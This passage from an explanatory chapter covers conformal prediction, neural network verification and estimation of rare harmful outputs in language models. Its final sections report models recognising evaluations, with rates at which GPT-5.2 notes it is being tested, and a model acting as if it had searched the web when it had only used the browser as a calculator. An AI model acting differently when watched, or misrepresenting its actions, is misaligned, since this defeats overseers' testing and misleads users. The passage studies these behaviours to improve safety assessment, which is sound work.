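| Strict | 100 | 4 | 7.8% | passes |
| Medium | 150 | 8 | 8.5% | passes |
| Loose | 200 | 16 | 11% | fails |

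The system uses the medium threshold. The loose threshold had an observed error rate of only 8%, but that could easily be luck. The final choice can be unsafe only if the first truly unsafe threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Testing several thresholds therefore needs no further correction.

Saeed and colleagues tried the method on types of question that were missing from the marked cases. The guarantee doesn't cover such questions, and the error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. When the system instead answered only if a conformal set had a single option, the error rate exceeded the target in 9 to 14 of the 27. Even on familiar questions, up to about 3 failures in 27 would be unsurprising, because each threshold has up to a 10% chance of being unsafe.

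### No guarantee for every input

Ranges with the right coverage on average can still fail for a whole group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Ranges with 95% coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Each patient would prefer a range that has a 95% chance of being right for someone with their exact age, symptoms and history.

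No useful method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that a method with this guarantee for every distribution must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. The exceptions are inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly, such as a question that many users ask word for word.

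The proof uses the fact that outcomes could be unusual in a group too small for the data to reveal. Suppose a patient belongs to a group of almost identical patients who make up one millionth of the population. A sample of 1,000 patients has only about a 0.1% chance of including anyone from the group. Now suppose a second population differs from the real one only in this group, where outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and some huge number M. To cover 90% of the group's outcomes, the range has to be at least 0.9 × M long on average.

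The data look the same in both worlds 99.9% of the time, so the method has to give nearly the same long range in the real world too. M can be arbitrarily large, so no finite length is enough. With a fixed list of options, we could instead define the second world so that any one option is always right within the group. Every option would then have to appear in the set about 90% of the time, which is no better than using random scores.

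Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Ranges with 99.5% average coverage satisfy it, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But these ranges are often very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give much narrower ones if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group.

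A more practical solution is to choose a few groups in advance, such as easy and hard questions, and find a separate threshold for each. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this approach and a similar one that uses a separate threshold for each possible right answer. Each group needs enough marked cases, and coverage may still be uneven within a group.

### When new cases differ from old ones

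Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, but a small shift can do only limited damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The set contains the right answer" is an event, so for any given threshold its probability can't change by more than this distance. Therefore

coverage on new cases ≥ 1 − α − total variation distance

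Suppose 20% of the old questions were hard, 40% of the new ones are, and nothing else has changed. The distance is 0.2, so coverage of 90% can fall to 70% at worst. If the sets cover 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, coverage on the new questions is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves related bounds for cases that depend on each other.

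In November 2026, Fayyazi and colleagues tested the bound with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. They set the thresholds on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a target of 88%, and then used them on harder questions. Their version of the bound subtracts a further half a point:

| Test questions | Estimated distance | Calculated lower limit | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
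| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra (MATH-Algebra) | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage stayed above the calculated limit every time, but those limits are not real guarantees. Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distance from three rough features: how often the model solved the problems, how much its response lengths varied, and how many words the questions shared with the original ones. Such features can hide differences between two distributions but not create them, so the estimate tends to be too low. Almost anyone can tell a school arithmetic problem from a graduate physics question, so the true distance is probably close to 1, where the bound guarantees no coverage. The measured fall from 88% to 70% is better evidence of what to expect from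 a similar shift.

### Changing the settings of the same model

Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. In their October 2026 audit, Doula and Mühlhäuser changed only the temperature and the number format, which companies often adjust to save memory. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the multiple-choice example, probabilities of 0.48, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.05 become about 0.65, 0.26, 0.08 and 0.01. With the old cutoff of 0.15, the set loses option C, although the model has no more information than before.

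The audit covered 12 combinations of settings. The table shows average coverage for the eight models when they ran in a 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 90%:

| Test | Threshold from the same settings | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

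On a fourth test, choosing actions on a phone, coverage changed by only a few points on average. Some changes of settings raised coverage, so the effect is hard to predict. The safest remedy is to find a new threshold after every change. If the settings may vary without warning, an engineer can find a threshold for each combination and use the largest. Using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly every case, but it also made the sets larger. For one model on DBPedia-14, which has 14 categories, the average set grew from 3.5 categories to 6.0.

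### Certifying a system or refusing to

A company may also need a system to answer a minimum share of questions, since one that always abstains makes no errors. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied when it is possible to guarantee both a minimum share of answers and a maximum error rate on a new kind of question. Their method uses marked questions from the old source and unmarked ones from the new source, and either certifies a threshold or refuses to certify one.

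The method corrects for the shift by reweighting the old cases. Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If 20% of the old questions were hard, its error rate was 8%. If 40% of the new ones are hard, the reweighted rate is 11%, so the system no longer meets a 10% target. The correction assumes that the shift changes only the mix of known question types, not the error rate within each type. Liu, Qiao and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, some cases cannot be certified reliably, however much data the company collects.

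In an August 2026 study, Liu, Qiao and colleagues aimed to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The marked questions were about Wikipedia articles, and the new ones about news stories. The method did not approve the model in any of the 2,000 runs, half with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After checking the marked answers to the news questions, they estimated that the two models could answer only 5% and 21% of them within the error limit. A simpler method without the safety margins approved the Llama model in 99.9% of runs, and 27.8% of the model's answers were wrong.

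Withholding certification was correct here, but the method also fails to certify a threshold in many cases where certification is possible. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 8, while a version given the exact shift did so in 583. Neither version wrongly certified a threshold. In one setting, the practical method needed 64 times as much data as the other version to certify every time. Certification takes more data when the goal is closer to the best the model can do. In the main simulation, halving the margin between the two roughly quadrupled the number of marked cases required.

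## Bounding a network's outputs over a range of inputs

Answer sets with 90% coverage still miss the right answer in one case out of ten, and nobody knows in advance which ones. That isn't good enough if a single failure could cause a crash, or if an attacker can choose the input. In formal verification, researchers try to prove that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a given region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, applied it to prototype networks that help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that these networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

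For image classifiers, the property usually verified is that the label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. Testing can't establish this. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8. A standard attack with ten random starts found no change within ε that altered the network's label, but an exhaustive search found one that changed the label to 2.

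### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If μ lists the midpoints of the input ranges and r lists their half-widths, the output ranges have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The half-widths add up even where weights are negative, because in the worst case every input moves in the most harmful direction. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. It turns a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

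Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose a positive y means "stop sign". For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The table shows the ranges when each input can change by up to 0.1 or up to 0.3.

| | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
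| x₁ + x₂ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| h₁ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Calculated range of y | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| True range of y | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

For changes up to 0.1, y stays above zero, which proves that the label can't change. For changes up to 0.3, the calculated range for y includes negative values, so the proof fails even though the label still can't change.

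The ranges are too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x₁ and x₂. The simplest case is x − x, with x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1, but the answer is always 0.

The excess width can grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a tighter method with intervals for some inner layers of digit classifiers. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

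However, interval propagation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so Gowal and colleagues could calculate the bounds at every training step and penalise the network for the worst scores within them. This training made the intervals tight.

### Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

A tighter method bounds each unit with straight-line formulas in the original inputs, so that terms like x − x cancel. A ReLU is not a straight line if its input z can have either sign, so the method encloses it between two lines:

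λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l and u are the limits on z, and λ can be any number from 0 to 1. For changes up to 0.3 in the example, h₁ is always x₁ + x₂, and h₂ is at most 0.917 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Therefore

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.917(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092

This is smallest when x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. The lower bound is now positive, so no input in the range changes the label. The upper bound depends on λ. It is 2.1 when λ = 0 and 1.6 when λ = 1. The α-CROWN method uses gradient descent to find a good value of λ for each unit.

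Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, y equals 2x₂, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6. If the difference is negative, y equals x₁ + x₂, which lies between 1.4 and 1.6. Together, the two cases give the true range of y, 0.4 to 1.6.

Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 uncertain ReLUs can produce about a million. Modern verifiers check thousands of cases at once on a GPU and split only where the bounds are too loose. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% in wide networks without changing the bounds. But during branch-and-bound, the λ values took up more memory than the weights.

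### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a given property anywhere in an input region is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute this clause:

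1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast, exact verifier could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1. To enforce this, two ReLUs can compute the distance between an input x and 0.5, and the property can require this distance to be 0.5. The original paper used a different construction that also allowed values such as 0.5. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021.

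A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks of that size, because their method could ignore many of the ReLUs. NP-completeness rules out a fast method that works on every network only if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed. Even then, little follows about any particular network, and fast methods that sometimes answer "don't know" remain possible. A long enough search would always answer these questions about networks, unlike the undecidable questions about programs discussed earlier.

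The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many of its units could be either active or inactive within the input region than on its total number of units. A large network can therefore be easier to verify over a tiny region than a small network over a wide one.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty and avoids looking inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input within a distance of

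R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The formula holds because moving the input by a distance d cannot lower the label's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than R. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.64.

The exact value of p is unknown, so an engineer estimates a lower limit for it from the noisy copies. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit with 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.91. The confidence level accounts for the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the lower limit too high. If the limit is correct, the guarantee holds for every input within the radius, whereas the coverage of a conformal set allows for exceptions among inputs.

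Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the method on ImageNet photographs, which other certification methods could not handle at the time. They certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. The radius is a limit on the square root of the sum of squared changes to the image's values. For a typical image with about 150,000 values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range, or every value to change by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

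More noise can give a larger radius, but it hides details the classifier needs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slow because it has to process many copies of each input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this slowness as the method's main weakness.

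### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares the best verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound. A tool that two researchers built in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second with 3,108.

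The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. Most of the other networks had fewer than 10 million parameters. The success rate is also high partly because participants voted on which problems to include in the main track.

Provable robustness to changes in every pixel is still modest. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues could prove that a network would label 32% of CIFAR-10 test images (small photographs in ten categories) correctly when every pixel value could change by up to 8/255. Ladner and colleagues report 35% for a network trained with recent methods, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 57%, much lower than a normal classifier's.

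The verifier's time limit can lower these figures. When pixels could change by up to 2/255, Ladner and colleagues report proofs for 66.0% of images with one network and 60.3% with a wider version. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images with the first network and 14.3% with the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust. At 1,000 seconds per image, the wider network's unresolved images alone took almost 17 days of computation.

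A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and another leading tool made 94. To catch these errors, the competition includes 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much like the networks in the NP-completeness proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

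### Transformers

Language models are transformers, and their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs because they multiply two uncertain quantities. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as at a very early stage. If the two quantities, q and k, both lie between −1 and 1, one valid upper bound on their product is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1 this gives 3, although the product is −1. Another valid bound, k − q + 1, gives exactly −1 there but is loose elsewhere. Liu, Zhang and Zhao combined such pairs of bounds with a ReLU, which let them use existing methods for tightening ReLU bounds. They tested this on small text classifiers, including TinyBERT.

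One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses two transformers that classify small photographs. They have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, to make them easier to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 inputs, they certified that the most probable next token would stay the same if every number in the input's embeddings changed by up to 0.002. That is at most about 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the result doesn't cover changing even one word. The calculation also includes an error term that they estimated by sampling and doubled for safety, so the result isn't a strict proof.

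*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes a model to make it easier to verify. In a model the size of GPT-2, it replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program, then proves several properties of the new mechanism on 1,280 prompts. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't verify the original GPT-2. Still, building simpler parts into a model may be more promising than trying to verify it afterwards.

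### Proving average performance

Another approach is to prove a lower bound on a model's average accuracy. If the possible inputs are finite, running the model on all of them gives the exact average, but there may be far too many to run. Knowing how the model works can shorten the proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, there are 16.8 million inputs. But if the model works by attending more to larger numbers, much of the proof can be done by comparing only 4,096 pairs of numbers. Gross and colleagues found that understanding the model better allowed shorter proofs.

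The main obstacle was many small errors with no simple pattern. A short proof has to assume they all add up in the worst possible way, as interval arithmetic does. If each layer can triple an error, ten layers can multiply it by 59,049.

People also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate these proofs with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers using one shared set of features. In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

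### What a frontier language model would need

The most advanced language models have at least a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2, and they generate long texts one token at a time. A guarantee about a whole answer would have to cover every token and the effect of earlier tokens on later ones. For an agent, it would also have to cover whatever websites and programs send back.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to define the range of inputs. "Every way of asking for the same thing" is harder to write down than "every pixel changes by at most 8/255". One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its creators generated variations of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The box includes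 points that match no real sentence and may leave out rewordings that nobody thought of, so a proof about the box may not cover every sentence with the same meaning.

The required output is even harder to specify. Engineers can state precisely that a label must not change, although the label may have been wrong to begin with. Nobody has a formula for "this answer is true" or "this advice won't help someone build a weapon". A second network could check the answers, but a proof that every answer passes is useful only if the check is accurate.

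Some narrower properties, such as "the agent never sends a payment above $100", are easy to state, and it is usually better to enforce them with ordinary software outside the network. If the payment system rejects larger amounts, the limit holds whatever the model outputs, provided the software is correct and the agent can't get around it, for example by splitting a large payment into several small ones.

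## Estimating how often rare behaviour will occur

Since nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never behave in some unwanted way, developers have to estimate how often it will. They may test a model on thousands of inputs, but it may receive billions after release, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can occur every day.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model gives 10,000 independent test answers and none of them shows the unwanted behaviour. If the true failure rate is p, a clean result on n tests has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

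(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. To lower the limit to 1 in 100 million, a company would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

Even this limit assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the marking software detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles. Ten thousand small variations on 100 questions may provide much less assurance than 10,000 unrelated questions.

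### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing. A query that produced a safe answer might produce an unwanted one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability, p, for each test query and used the highest values to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. They first converted each probability into a score:

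ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries scoring above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest test scores. For n future queries, they used the score at which S equals 1/n as the forecast, then converted that score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

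For example, suppose a developer scores 999 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The highest has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and stands for the top 1 in 1,000 queries. The tenth highest has a probability of 1 in a million and stands for the top 1 in 100. The line then has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and the score rises by 0.405 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries:

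| Queries | Score of the worst query | Its probability of an unwanted output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The worst test query would typically produce the behaviour once in thousands of attempts, but the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in 60.

The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unwanted output, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk.

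"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to produce a given behaviour, and to forecast the total risk for up to 500,000. In tests of whether Claude models would give harmful information, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores.

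The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with up to 10,000 queries, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers instead, and the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

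The researchers acknowledge several limits. The method gives no range around its forecast, and the ten highest scores depend partly on which queries happened to be in the test. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, whereas a real deployment may be millions of times larger than its test set. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study users who change their queries in response to the model.

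### Whether the tail keeps its shape

A later test on real user prompts was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts with a toxicity label and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was about 60 times too low.

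Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The third cause is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including one, but a million uses will include about 100, and a line fitted to the scores of ordinary queries doesn't account for them.

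The curvature is also hard to measure. Statisticians describe the shape of a tail with an index, ξ, which is zero for the straight line above, positive for a heavier tail and negative for one that ends at a fixed limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of an estimate from k tail scores as about (1 + ξ)/√k. That formula is for large samples, but with ten scores it suggests an error of about 0.3, so ten scores can't reliably distinguish a ξ of zero from 0.3 or −0.3. In the example above, if the slope at the highest test score is kept fixed, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1.7% when ξ is zero, 20% when it is 0.3 and 0.3% when it is −0.3.

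Small samples can mislead. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Several models also seemed to have very heavy tails, but only because the toxicity scores could not go above 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, the tails were close to exponential. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models would take about 31,000 prompts per model if the tail is the top 5% of scores.

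Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its tail is easier to forecast, using only changes that lower its risk scores. This training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a median factor of 3.3 for one model on the toxic prompts. The method may help developers, but an outside assessor can't retrain a finished model.

### Estimating the risk of one query with fewer samples

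These forecasts require a probability for each query, and direct sampling is slow when that probability is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the work with importance sampling. They sampled answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, then weighted each one to correct for the change:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

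Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original model and the copy give to that answer. Suppose the original produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the copy does so 20% of the time. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight P(x)/Q(x) of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. The copy can't be too different from the original, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate.

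On 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct samples also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. For four of the five models, the most probable answer was harmful for at most 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 samples per request, 18% to 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer, depending on the model.

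Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, for a total of 7,725 queries. Ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a low estimate for one wording gives little assurance about another.

They randomly assigned 30% of these queries to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

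1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of test queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does is 63%. These predictions were close to the results, but this was a much easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split puts some wordings of almost every request in both. The formula also doesn't extrapolate the tail, so if no test query exceeds τ, it gives a risk of zero however large n is.

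The method needs access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering, although they describe how to extend it.

### Outputs too rare to sample

For some outputs, even finding one example is difficult. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities from 4.3 billion samples but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

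One approach searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them, as in importance sampling. Another split the network's internal values for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat direct sampling, and the input search was the more accurate of the two. However, Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, and those probabilities would be unknown in practice.

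Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without that adjustment. The input search often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining the internal values tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

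1. Draw a set of samples and score how close each one comes to producing the output.
2. Keep the closest, for example the top 10%.
3. Make varied copies of those, keeping only copies that are at least as close as the cutoff.
4. Repeat until some samples produce the output, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

If a behaviour requires five stages, each with a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is 1 in 100,000, although no single stage is rare. Parulekar and Liu varied the network's internal values instead of its text. Their method was generally more accurate than an older one, which tends to overestimate, when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method did better when underestimates counted much more, so a company worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer it.

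Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only prompts and responses. They estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, which look little like real requests. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

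### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI has checked some estimates against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Software then marked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same software marked the new model's real conversations. The study covered four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the results.

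Across 60 behaviour-model pairs, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that is probably because some behaviours are consistently more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it beat the no-change forecast on 8. For large changes in the rate of prohibited content across the releases, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard test made of difficult prompts.

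The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the real product. They calculate that without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

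Outsiders can use public conversations instead of a company's private records. With a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With either source, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. New features can also lead to behaviour that would never appear in a simulation based on old conversations.

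### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real users. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

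A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act differently in one, but if it does, a clean result could be almost worthless. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 100 of 10,000 tests provide any information about its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100. That limit would allow 3 million failures in 100 million uses.

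Tests built from real conversations reduce this problem. On three measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. Agents are harder to test realistically because they act on files and websites. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools. When that model had access to the original records and code, a GPT-5.4 judge could hardly tell the imitated responses from real ones.

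Developers can also check what a model writes for signs that it is aware of being tested. In tests of misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for another model and finds ordinary levels in all but one set of tests. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is not evidence that the model is unaware.
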